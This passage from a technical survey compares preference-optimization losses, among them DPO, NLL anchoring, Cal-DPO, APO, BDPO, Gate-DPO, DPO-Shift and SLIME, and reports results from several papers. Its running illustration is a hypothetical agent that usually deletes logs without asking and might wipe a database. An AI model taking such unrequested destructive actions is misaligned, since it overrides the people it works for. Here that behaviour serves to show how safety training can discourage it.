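Shen and colleagues also found a smaller benefit from the NLL term than Pang and colleagues did. They repeatedly trained Mistral NeMo on pairs of its own responses to general instructions, and adding the term to DPO barely changed benchmark scores. They concluded that it mainly stabilizes the policy's output distribution. The term helped more when they combined it with a DPO variant that requires a larger margin on pairs where the reference model already favors the chosen response. On its own, that variant lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. The difference between the two studies fits the earlier observation that displacement does more damage in math than in general instruction-following.

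In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to pick random integers from a given range, using comparisons that favored groups of evenly spread numbers over groups of unevenly spread ones. Without an NLL term to anchor the chosen responses, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range. The numbers in both groups lay within the range, so the comparisons taught the model how to spread its numbers but not to keep them in the range.

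### How large is α in practice?

Published weights for the NLL term differ by orders of magnitude, partly because papers define the term differently. Pang and colleagues used 1. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 with a version of IPO and 0.001 with a version of DPO for the random numbers, and they omitted the term from their DPO runs on fiction writing. The term has also been used to train large production models. Shen and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as a precedent, and Cho and colleagues cite NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-4.

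A fairer comparison divides the NLL term's weight on the chosen log-probability by DPO's starting weight, β/2. For a 200-token solution, Pang and colleagues' averaged term has a weight of 1/200 = 0.005, which is 10% of DPO's 0.05. In Wang and colleagues' DPO runs on random numbers, where β was 0.01 and a response was only a few tokens long, the ratio is roughly 20%. Both NLL terms therefore start out modest relative to DPO's weight.

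Whether the NLL term is summed or averaged over tokens affects one of the main objections to it. Cho and colleagues argue that at the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the NLL term outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response at least tenfold. This is true of the summed term in their formula, which starts at 20 times DPO's weight. But Pang and colleagues used the same values with an averaged term, which for a 200-token response exceeds DPO's push only once the margin reaches about 29 nats. A developer who copies α = 1 from one implementation to another may therefore get an anchor hundreds of times stronger or weaker than intended.

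### The NLL term as pessimism about the reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the same term from a different problem. A reward model fitted to a finite dataset can be badly wrong about responses that the data hardly cover, and a policy trained to maximize that reward will seek out the errors. They therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favorable reward that still fits the data reasonably well. Leaving out the prompt, the objective is

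$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]-\eta\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how poorly the reward fits the preference labels, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The baseline is needed because preference data determine only differences in reward.

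The derivation then takes three steps. First, under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and minimum can trade places without changing the resulting policy. Second, the best policy for a fixed reward is the one from DPO's derivation, and the largest value of the expected reward minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty is $\beta\log Z$. What remains inside the first term is $\beta\log Z-r(y')$. Third, substituting DPO's expression for the reward turns this remainder into the negative implicit reward of the baseline response:

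$$\beta\log Z-r(y')=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

The reference model is fixed, so minimizing this is the same as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of $y'$. If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, the whole objective becomes DPO plus an NLL term with weight α = ηβ.

In the disk example, the labels don't include a comparison between deleting the logs without asking and asking first. A pessimistic reward scores the unlabeled alternative below the chosen response, so the policy gains no reward by moving towards it.

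Liu and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on N preference pairs, its expected reward is lower than a comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The data must cover the comparison policy, meaning that a reward that fits the pairs well can't be far wrong about how that policy compares with the baseline. The data don't have to cover bad policies. This suits the disk example, because a policy that asks first resembles the chosen responses even if no pair mentions deleting without asking.

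But the theorem doesn't justify a weight like 1. It sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so α shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the true reward is among the candidates and that training finds the exact optimum. The result supports a mild preference for the chosen responses where the labels provide no information, but the right strength has to be found by experiment.

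Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models in the Zephyr series with η = 0.005. At the start of training, the NLL term's weight relative to DPO's is ηβ/(β/2) = 2η, or 1%, for any β. The floor is also loose, and with β = 0.1 it would allow an average fall of nearly 1,400 nats. The chosen responses still kept notably higher log-probabilities than under DPO, a larger effect than such a small weight would suggest.

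The gains in quality were modest. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the DPO ones in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with 150 prompts per model, chance could explain those differences. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation graded from 1 to 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92.

### The cost of imitating the chosen text

DPOP's penalty disappears once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, but the NLL term keeps raising that probability until it reaches one. DPO's gradient shrinks meanwhile, so late in training the policy is mostly learning to imitate the chosen responses. Cho and colleagues object that this moves the model away from the reference model and increases the risk of overfitting.

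The paper plots the loss for a chosen response with a reference probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1 to illustrate the sensitivity to α. With the summed term, the loss still behaves like DPO's at α = 0.01 and α = 0.1. At α = 1 it favors raising the chosen response's probability, as intended, and at α = 10 it pulls the policy far from the reference model. The useful range of α will be different, however, for responses with log-probabilities of −40 and −300.

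Imitating the chosen responses also does harm if they are worse than what the model would write. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that a preference label records only which of two responses is better. If the chosen response deserves 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the model usually writes responses worth 9, raising the probability of the chosen response makes the model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

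A safety dataset can easily have this problem. A developer who writes hundreds of pairs about destructive commands may put most of the effort into the rejected responses and reuse the same two stilted sentences for the safe ones. The NLL term would then teach the agent to ask before deleting, but also to write stilted sentences. DPOP would mostly just keep the safe responses from becoming less likely.

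Neither anchor directly protects good responses that are absent from the data. In the disk example, the chosen text has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, while the agent asks first, in some wording, 29% of the time. A policy that kept that exact text at e⁻⁴⁰ and otherwise always deleted the logs without asking would satisfy every floor in this section. In practice, raising the chosen text's probability also tends to raise that of similar texts, but that protection depends on how the model generalizes.

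A toy example from Liu and colleagues has the same limitation. It has three responses, a, b and c, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label ranks a above b. DPO permits a policy that splits its probability equally between a and c, although c is the worst of the three. With the NLL term, all the probability goes to a. That is the right result here, but the loss would do the same if c were another good response.

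A developer can reduce this problem by anchoring more than the chosen response. Liu and colleagues' derivation allows baselines other than the chosen responses, and they mention the initial model's own responses as one option. For the disk example, a developer could sample replies from the agent before training, keep the ones that ask first and apply the NLL term to those. The anchor would then cover many natural wordings that are likely under the policy, and none of the agent's unsafe habits. Their experiments used only the chosen responses, so they don't show how well this works.

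### Fixing the level of both responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a separate target for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\Big(\Delta^+-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\Delta^-+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the chosen response should gain 5 nats and the rejected one should lose 5. The loss starts at 0.69 + 25 + 25 = 50.7. As long as the loss is no higher than that later, neither squared term can exceed 50.7, so the chosen response can't have fallen by more than 2.1 nats, or the rejected one by more than 12.1. Unlike DPOP's bound, this bound doesn't loosen as the rejected response falls, and it limits how far both responses can fall. As with IPO, the bound holds only for a single pair.

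Cal-DPO's squared terms initially push each log-probability towards its target with a weight of 10, while the logistic term, which has no β inside it, adds only 0.5. Cal-DPO is therefore close to two separate regressions. As with DPO, a far off-policy rejected response gets the same initial push as any other rejected response, but in Cal-DPO the push ends once the response's log-probability has fallen by about 5 nats, and reverses if it falls further.

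Xiao and colleagues describe the targets as calibrating the implicit reward to the true reward. When only labels are available, they set the true reward to +1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one. But as with IPO, the chosen response can't always reach its target. A one-token or very predictable answer may have less than 5 nats to gain, and the loss would keep pushing it towards a probability above 1.

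During training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it from 28.1% to 34.9%. Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B with several losses and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model and with the chosen responses. The table gives the average win rate in percent.

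| Loss | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| DPOP | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5 | 69.1 |

Adding the NLL term gave worse results than plain DPO on both tasks, whereas Pang and colleagues found that it gave better results in math. DPOP stayed within about two points of DPO. Keeping the probability of the chosen response high doesn't necessarily produce better answers when many different answers are acceptable.

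D'Oosterlinck and colleagues take a different approach and let the developer decide which way the chosen response should move. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) has two main versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\beta\Delta^+)+\sigma(\beta\Delta^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(\beta\Delta^+)-\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data whose chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected one more, and suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the model's own. For the disk example, a developer would want APO-zero, since asking first is better than the agent's habit of deleting without asking.

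APO-zero sets no floor for the chosen response, despite the "anchored" in its name. Its loss starts at zero and, like DPO's, rises above its starting value only if Δ⁺ < Δ⁻. The chosen response could therefore fall by 299 nats if the rejected one fell by 300. The upward push on the chosen response is strongest at the reference level and fades in both directions. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.025 at the start and 0.0007 once the chosen response has lost 50 nats, so the anchor is weakest after a large fall, when it would be most useful. APO-zero is safer than DPO in one respect, because its push on the rejected response fades as that response falls, whatever the chosen one does.

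D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct with four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure comes from whichever of 18 checkpoints scored best on that same test, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

| Where the pairs came from | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Fine-tuning on chosen |
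|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, ranked by AI | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 | −2.0 |
| The model's own responses, ranked by AI | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| The model's response (rejected) and GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it (chosen) | 0.6 | 7.7 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| The model's response (rejected) and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo (chosen) | −5.0 | −1.7 | −6.5 | 2.5 |

As predicted, APO-down did best when weaker models had written most of the chosen responses, and APO-zero did best when the chosen responses were revisions by a stronger model.

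In the last two rows, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. When the chosen response was a light revision of the rejected one, APO-zero produced the largest gain in the table. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new response from scratch, DPO and both versions of APO made the model worse, and only fine-tuning on the chosen responses helped. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the decline to irrelevant differences between the responses, which training with these losses reinforces as readily as the relevant ones.

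The rejected responses in those two datasets were the model's own, so the experiment doesn't test far off-policy ones. But a handwritten disastrous response usually differs from the safe one in wording, format and length as well as in the dangerous command. The result suggests writing the two responses identically up to the decisive action, whichever anchor the loss uses.

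## What happens when the loss limits the push on the rejected response itself?

An anchor offsets the push on the rejected response by pushing harder on the chosen one. Several losses from 2025 and 2026 instead weaken the push on the rejected response. This can protect the chosen response just as well, but it brings training closer to plain imitation, so the model may learn less about what to avoid. When a rejected response is already very improbable, Bounded-DPO (BDPO) starts by pushing it down like any other, Gate-DPO hardly pushes it at all, and SLIME pushes it back up.

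### A cap on what the rejected response can add

In BDPO, Cho and colleagues keep DPO's formula but replace the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=m\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$$

The weight m lies between 0 and 1. With Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ again standing for the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the loss is

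$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta^+-\log\big(m\,e^{\Delta^-}+1-m\big)\big]\Big)$$

At m = 1, the inner logarithm equals Δ⁻, so the loss is the same as DPO's. At m = 0, the rejected response drops out of the loss. Cho and colleagues recommend m = 0.5, which worked best in their tests.

If training drives the rejected response's probability to zero, $e^{\Delta^-}$ also goes to zero, and the rejected side adds −log(1 − m) to the expression in square brackets. That is 0.69 nats for m = 0.5, 2.3 for m = 0.9 and 4.6 for m = 0.99. In DPO, the same drop in probability would add an infinite amount. Any further reduction in BDPO's loss has to come from the chosen response, and for a single pair the loss reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has probability one.

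The cap also creates a floor. At the start of training, the expression in brackets is zero. If the pair's loss is no higher later, the expression is at least zero, so

$$\Delta^+\ \ge\ \log\big(m\,e^{\Delta^-}+1-m\big)\ \ge\ \log(1-m)$$

The chosen response therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − m of its reference probability. With m = 0.5, the log-probability of the chosen response in the disk example can't fall below −40.7 nats, however far that of the database response falls. A summed NLL term with α = 1 gives the same lower bound.

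Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair, assuming that every training step lowers the loss. As with the other losses, an average over many pairs can hide a much larger fall for one chosen response. With 1,000 pairs, β = 0.1 and no change in the other chosen responses, that fall could be about 350 nats.

### BDPO still pushes a negligible response at first

BDPO's weight on the rejected log-probability is DPO's logistic weight, computed from the capped margin, times the policy's share of the mixture:

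$$\frac{m\,e^{\Delta^-}}{m\,e^{\Delta^-}+1-m}$$

With m = 0.5, this share is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after the rejected response has lost one nat, 0.05 after three and 0.007 after five. The push therefore fades quickly, but only after the response has fallen relative to the reference model. The database response initially gets half the push DPO would give it, whether it starts at −300 nats or at −60.

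That may be enough to do some harm, since a fall of only 1.6 nats did harm in the earlier example with three possible actions. After a fall of that size, BDPO's push still has about a third of its initial strength. The total effect also grows with the amount of data, because each handwritten example of a disastrous response gets its own brief push.

Cho and colleagues also favor BDPO because its gradient with respect to the rejected probability stays bounded, whereas DPO's contains the factor 1/π_θ, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But for the database response, BDPO's bound is about e³⁰⁰. The difference also matters less than it seems, because training updates the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the factor 1/π_θ cancels and DPO's weight on the log-probability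 never exceeds β. BDPO's practical advantage is that its weight fades as the rejected log-probability falls by a few nats.

### Gate-DPO looks at the probability itself

Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected term by a gate, g, that depends on how probable the response's tokens are under the current policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta^+-g\,\Delta^-]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-\tau_g)\big)$$

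In the sequence-level version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the threshold $\tau_g$ is 0.10. The gradient calculation treats the gate $g$ as a constant, so training can't lower the loss by changing it.

For the database response, $s$ is 0.0067, so the gate $g$ is about 0.009 from the first step. The push on the rejected response therefore starts at 0.0005 instead of DPO's 0.05, while the chosen response keeps its full starting weight. The gate is half open when the tokens' log-probabilities average −2.3 nats. In the pair about deleting the logs without asking, suppose the rejected response has 30 tokens averaging −1 nat. Then $s$ is 0.37 and the gate is fully open, so the push against what the agent actually tends to do starts as strong as it would under DPO.

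The gate also preserves the push on the chosen response. If training on other pairs lowered the database response's log-probability by 300 nats, DPO's margin would be so wide that neither response in this pair would get any noticeable push. Under Gate-DPO, the same fall would add only 2 nats to the gated margin, and the chosen response would still get a weight of 0.045. When Mouiche and Bahi tracked this weight in eight combinations of model and dataset, gating slowed its decline in seven.

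The token-level version limits the push on far off-policy responses much less. It sets $s$ to the lowest tenth of the token probabilities and the threshold to 0.005. Since $s$ can't be negative, $g$ can't fall below σ(−0.25) ≈ 0.44, so the rejected term keeps at least 44% of its strength however improbable the response is.

Both versions can also miss a disastrous response that is mostly ordinary text. For example, suppose a 60-token response copies the agent's usual disk report except for a destructive command. The command's 8 tokens have log-probabilities of −12 nats each, and the other 52 have −0.3 each. The total is about −112 nats, so the model would never write this response. But its geometric mean probability per token is 0.16, which leaves the sequence-level gate 94% open. The token-level gate closes as far as it can, but is still 44% open. If the command had only four tokens, they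 would make up less than a tenth of the response, and the token-level gate would stay fully open. This is awkward because it is otherwise good practice to write the chosen and rejected responses identically up to the decisive action.

When the gate is nearly closed, the rejected response can even become more likely. In a small gradient step on one pair, it falls only if

$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle< g\,\lVert g^-\rVert^2$$

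where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. With g = 0.009, a slight overlap between the gradients is enough for the push on the chosen response to pull the rejected one up with it. Mouiche and Bahi use this to explain why rejected responses gained a little probability in some of their runs with LLaMA-7B. A gain of two nats wouldn't matter for a response at −300.

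Developers can apply the gate to other losses, but its position in the formula matters. Cal-DPO uses a squared distance to pull the rejected log-probability towards 5 nats below its reference value. Multiplying that square by g weakens the pull without moving the target. Multiplying the log-ratio inside the square by g would move the target to 5/g nats below the reference, or about 535 nats for the database response. Mouiche and Bahi also give a formula for combining the gate with BDPO, but they didn't test it. This combination would almost remove BDPO's initial push on the database response.

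### Scaling the rejected term for every pair

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use a simpler loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta^+-f\,\Delta^-]\big),\qquad 0<f<1$$

The factor $f$ is either fixed or changes linearly during training, and is the same for all pairs at any step. At $f=0.95$, the database response gets 95% of its usual starting push.

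To see what $f$ does, Yang and colleagues compare one gradient step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same parameters. Up to positive weights on each pair, the extra gain in the chosen log-probability is proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$$

and the change in how well the model separates the two responses is proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$$

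In a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on chat data, the first expression was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs and the second was negative for 82%. So for most pairs, reducing the rejected term helps the chosen response but weakens its separation from the rejected one. Yang and colleagues recommend values of $f$ close to 1 because small values make the model overfit the chosen responses and lose the contrast with the rejected ones.

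The inner product tends to be positive when the two responses are similar. If it is negative, pushing the rejected response down raises the chosen one, so a weaker push helps it less. A catastrophic script in an unfamiliar format might be such a case. Under the formula, $f$ should then be above 1, but when Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05 for every pair, the model soon produced unreadable text. As future work, they suggest choosing $f$ for each pair by the sign of its inner product. Even that rule would account for only the exact chosen response, not the other good responses that squeezing might suppress.

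DPO-Shift's guarantee is weak at the recommended settings. If a pair's loss is no higher than at the start, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by at most $f$ times as much as the rejected one's. With $f=0.95$, the chosen response could lose 285 nats while the rejected response loses 300. Matching DPOP's limit on this fall at $\lambda = 50$ would require $f=1/51$, which almost removes the rejected response from the loss.

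*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the factor for each pair to the gap between the two responses' rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, two correct answers to an arithmetic question have rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, so the factor is 0.04 and the loss hardly pushes down the slightly worse answer. This is sensible for near-ties, but a reward model should score wiping a database far below asking a question, which would bring the factor close to 1 and the loss close to DPO's. MaPPO therefore pushes hard on the database response, which Gate-DPO barely pushes because it is so improbable.

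The table compares the push in the disk example for β = 0.1, $m=0.5$ and $f=0.95$, with all 60 tokens of the database response equally probable. The second and third columns give the weight on the rejected log-probability, and the third assumes that the chosen log-probability hasn't changed. The last column gives the most the chosen log-probability can fall if the rejected one falls by 300 nats and the pair's loss is no higher than at the start.

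| Loss | Push at start | After a 10-nat fall | Largest chosen fall, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.027 | 300 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.048 | 0.026 | 285 |
| BDPO | 0.025 | 0.000002 | 0.7 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | 0.026 | 0.019 | 132 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 2.0 |

BDPO has the tightest floor, so it is the better choice when the main worry is the chosen text. Sequence-level Gate-DPO has by far the smallest initial push, which makes it better for limiting squeezing in other contexts, provided that the gate detects the response.

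### SLIME can raise the probability of a disaster

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, start from the observation that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct. Pushing them down too far could therefore damage the model's grammar or reasoning. Their loss has no reference model and adds three terms. One is an anchor on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.1 on its average log-probability per token. Another asks for a gap of 1.5 nats per token between the two responses and is zero once the gap is that wide. The remaining term penalizes low probabilities for the rejected tokens:

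$$0.1\times\frac{1}{|y^-|}\sum_t\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-\log p_t-1.25}\big)\Big]^{2.5}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in the rejected response. The penalty is small when a token is likely and grows steeply as the token becomes less likely, so minimizing the penalty raises the token's probability.

For an ordinary rejected answer, the penalty keeps the gap term from pushing it down too far. But in the disk example, the chosen response already leads by 4 nats per token, so the gap term is zero and only the penalty acts on the database response. When that response averages −5 nats per token, the penalty pushes its average log-probability up with a weight of 1.8, about 18 times the anchor's weight on the chosen response. The push is strongest on the least likely tokens. A token at −25 nats is pushed up about 16 times as hard as one at −5, and in a handwritten example of a disastrous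 response, the least likely tokens may well be the destructive command.

If the chosen response stayed at −1 nat per token, the penalty and the gap term would balance when the rejected tokens reached about −2.4 nats each. A 60-token response would still be far too unlikely to appear. But the probability of a bare six-token command would rise from about one in ten trillion to one in two million, which is no longer negligible for an agent that performs millions of tasks. The loss for this pair would not prevent this, though training on other data might.

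Afanasyev and Iov trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, where the penalty has a better rationale. Removing the penalty lowered Gemma3-4B's score on MT-Bench, which measures general chat quality, from 6.15 to 5.74, and removing the anchor lowered it to 5.21. A developer who wants to use SLIME with handwritten disastrous responses should turn the penalty off for those pairs. The database response would then have no effect on the loss, and the model would train only on the chosen one.

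### What the rejected response teaches

When the gate is almost closed, Gate-DPO's loss on the database pair is nearly −log σ(βΔ⁺). This protects the chosen response by giving up most of the comparison with the rejected one. The loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, with a weight that starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.012 once that response has gained 20 nats. BDPO reaches almost the same state once the rejected response has lost a few nats.

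The harm from limiting this push depends partly on the quality of the chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that preference tuning can succeed even when the chosen response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between two weak responses, and that it can take a model beyond the quality of its training data. A model that only imitates the chosen responses can't learn from that difference. If a developer writes both responses in the same stilted style, DPO makes the style more likely through the chosen response and less likely through the rejected one, so much of the effect cancels. If the gate is closed, nothing cancels, and the model learns the style along with the habit of asking.

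Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what the rejected part of DPO's loss contributes over a whole training run. They took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether a small step on each part of the loss would make those answers more or less likely. The calculation uses the inner product of two gradients to separate the effect of the chosen part from that of the rejected part, which a plot of log-probabilities can't do.

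Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. In Pythia, on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen part accounted for most of the effect and the rejected part had no clear effect of its own. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the chosen part at first moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected part worked against them. Later in training, the rejected part moved the model towards those answers and the chosen part worked against them. The rejected part had a similar late effect in Qwen.

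A part that works against the final answers can still be useful. The model's win rate fell when Wang and colleagues removed the rejected part early in training, and also when they removed the chosen part late. They conclude that whichever part isn't leading restrains the other. This suggests that imitating the chosen responses first and adding the contrast later would hurt performance. Yet their improved method gradually shifts weight from the chosen part to the rejected part, and it beat standard DPO on three models. Reducing the rejected part early may therefore be harmless or even helpful, even though removing it is harmful.

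These findings are a reason for caution about both BDPO and Gate-DPO. If the rejected part of the loss matters most on unfamiliar prompts and late in training, a loss that switches it off as soon as the rejected response becomes improbable could do so just when it would have become useful. But the rejected responses in these runs were ordinary chat answers. A gate that closes only for the few very bad handwritten responses in a dataset would keep most of the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

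### Does ruling out a disaster discourage milder unsafe actions?

The agent never wipes the database, so making that even less likely has almost no direct benefit. A developer who includes the pair presumably hopes for an indirect benefit, such as making the agent more careful with files in general. The test is whether training reduces how often the agent deletes the logs without asking.

The example with three actions shows why the answer could go either way. Suppose the loss pushes down only wiping the database, which has a probability of 0.01, in a small step on the last layer with a hidden embedding of length one. Squeezing acts through the token vectors to raise the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, which are 0.70 for deleting the logs without asking and 0.29 for asking first, so it favors deleting by 0.41.

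The step also changes the hidden embedding. Suppose one coordinate of the token vectors represents acting without permission. Its value is $a$ for deleting and wiping and $-a$ for asking, and the vectors for deleting and asking are otherwise alike. The probability-weighted average of this coordinate is $0.42a$. Pushing down wiping moves the hidden embedding towards the average vector and away from the vector for wiping, which changes this coordinate by $0.42a-a=-0.58a$. This raises the logit for asking by $0.58a^2$ and lowers the logit for deleting by the same amount, so asking gains $1.16a^2$ relative to deleting.

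Asking becomes more likely relative to deleting only if $1.16a^2$ exceeds 0.41, meaning $a$ must be above about 0.59. The lesson therefore carries over if the model strongly represents both actions as things it shouldn't do without permission. If it mainly represents one as database administration and the other as routine cleanup, squeezing outweighs the lesson and the milder unsafe action becomes more common. The push on the chosen response would help in both cases, but imitation alone provides that push.

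Wang and colleagues found that the rejected term influenced answers to prompts outside the training distribution, so some transfer is plausible. But they measured helpfulness, not the safety of actions, and they did not test the effect of rejecting something the model never does. A developer can test for transfer by training two copies of the agent on the same data, one with the rejected term on the handwritten disasters and one without it, and counting how often each deletes logs without asking.

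A more reliable way to change that habit is to use it as the rejected response. In the pair where deleting the logs starts at −30 nats and asking starts at −40, Gate-DPO pushes down deleting the logs at full strength as long as its tokens remain likely. BDPO pushes half as hard, and its push has nearly vanished once deleting the logs has fallen five nats. Asking is then still five nats behind and has to rise by that much to draw level.

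## How do these losses compare when trained on the same pairs?

In direct comparisons, IPO, Cal-DPO, BDPO and Gate-DPO all kept the chosen response more probable than plain DPO did. Their gains on benchmarks are smaller, and the ranking of the losses changes with the model, the task and the tuning. The rejected responses in these experiments were ordinary answers and summaries, so the results provide little direct evidence about a response as improbable as wiping the database.

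### What to measure

A growing margin is weak evidence that training is going well. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about a related measure, the share of pairs in which training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A rise in this share doesn't show that the model writes better responses.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, distinguish three ways for the margin between chosen and rejected responses to grow. Both responses can become more likely, with the chosen one gaining faster; both can become less likely, with the chosen one falling more slowly; or the rejected one can become less likely while the chosen one holds steady or becomes more likely. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with DIL-BCE, a loss that weights each response according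 to how its own likelihood has changed from the reference model. Both losses widened the margin, but DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses, while DIL-BCE lowered that of the rejected one and largely preserved that of the chosen one.

A useful comparison therefore reports the chosen and rejected responses separately and tracks texts outside the pair, where squeezing shows up. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model is also useful, but a small divergence isn't always good. For example, the agent initially asks before deleting the logs with probability 0.29 and deletes them without asking with probability 0.70. A policy that asks 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.17 nats, while one that deletes without asking 99% of the time has a divergence of only 0.31 nats, because the agent already usually did that. A developer also has to test what the model does to tell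 a good change from a bad one.

### Responses that training never mentions

Cho and colleagues first compared four losses on a toy task, in which a small neural network with random initial weights chose among four responses to each of four prompts. Each prompt had one preference pair, so two of its responses never appeared in training. (The paper's appendix instead describes two chosen and two rejected responses per prompt.) DPO and DPOP both shifted probability to some of the unseen responses, most clearly on two of the prompts. DPOP kept the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it. BDPO moved probability to the chosen response, as did DPO with the NLL term.

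This is expected from the minima of the four losses, since DPO and DPOP can reach theirs without making the chosen response likely. But the toy task treats every unseen response as bad, so a loss that made an agent always repeat one text would score perfectly.

Cho and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, for 100 epochs. They chose this extreme schedule to make the differences easy to see. They set β to 0.1, the NLL weight α to 1, and DPOP's penalty weight λ to 5. At that λ, the chosen response can lose up to a sixth as much log-probability as the rejected one. The last column of the table describes how each model answered when asked to solve x² + 3 = 12.

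| Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response | KL divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fell | fell further | 372 | repeated one equation |
| DPO with the NLL term | rose towards 100% | fell towards zero | 347 | a long string of fractions |
| DPOP | rose moderately | fell moderately | 240 | 0.8 |
| BDPO | rose moderately | fell moderately | 177 | 3 or −3 |

The NLL term protected the chosen responses but did not keep the model close to the reference model. After 100 epochs on so few texts, the model had largely memorized them, and it did no better than the DPO model on the equation. The BDPO model gave the right answer, but one line of its working was wrong. Even 177 nats is a large divergence, so BDPO and DPOP are close to the reference model only by comparison, although Cho and colleagues describe them as closely aligned with it.

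Cho and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, which fell under DPO and stayed high under BDPO. They interpret the drop as a sign that probability is moving to responses outside the data. But the drop matters only if similar responses also lose probability, which they consider likely but did not measure.

### Small differences on benchmarks

For the main tests, Cho and colleagues trained the models on all 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and evaluated them on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions. They also trained the small model on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and tested it on GSM8K. The table gives scores in percent.

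| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

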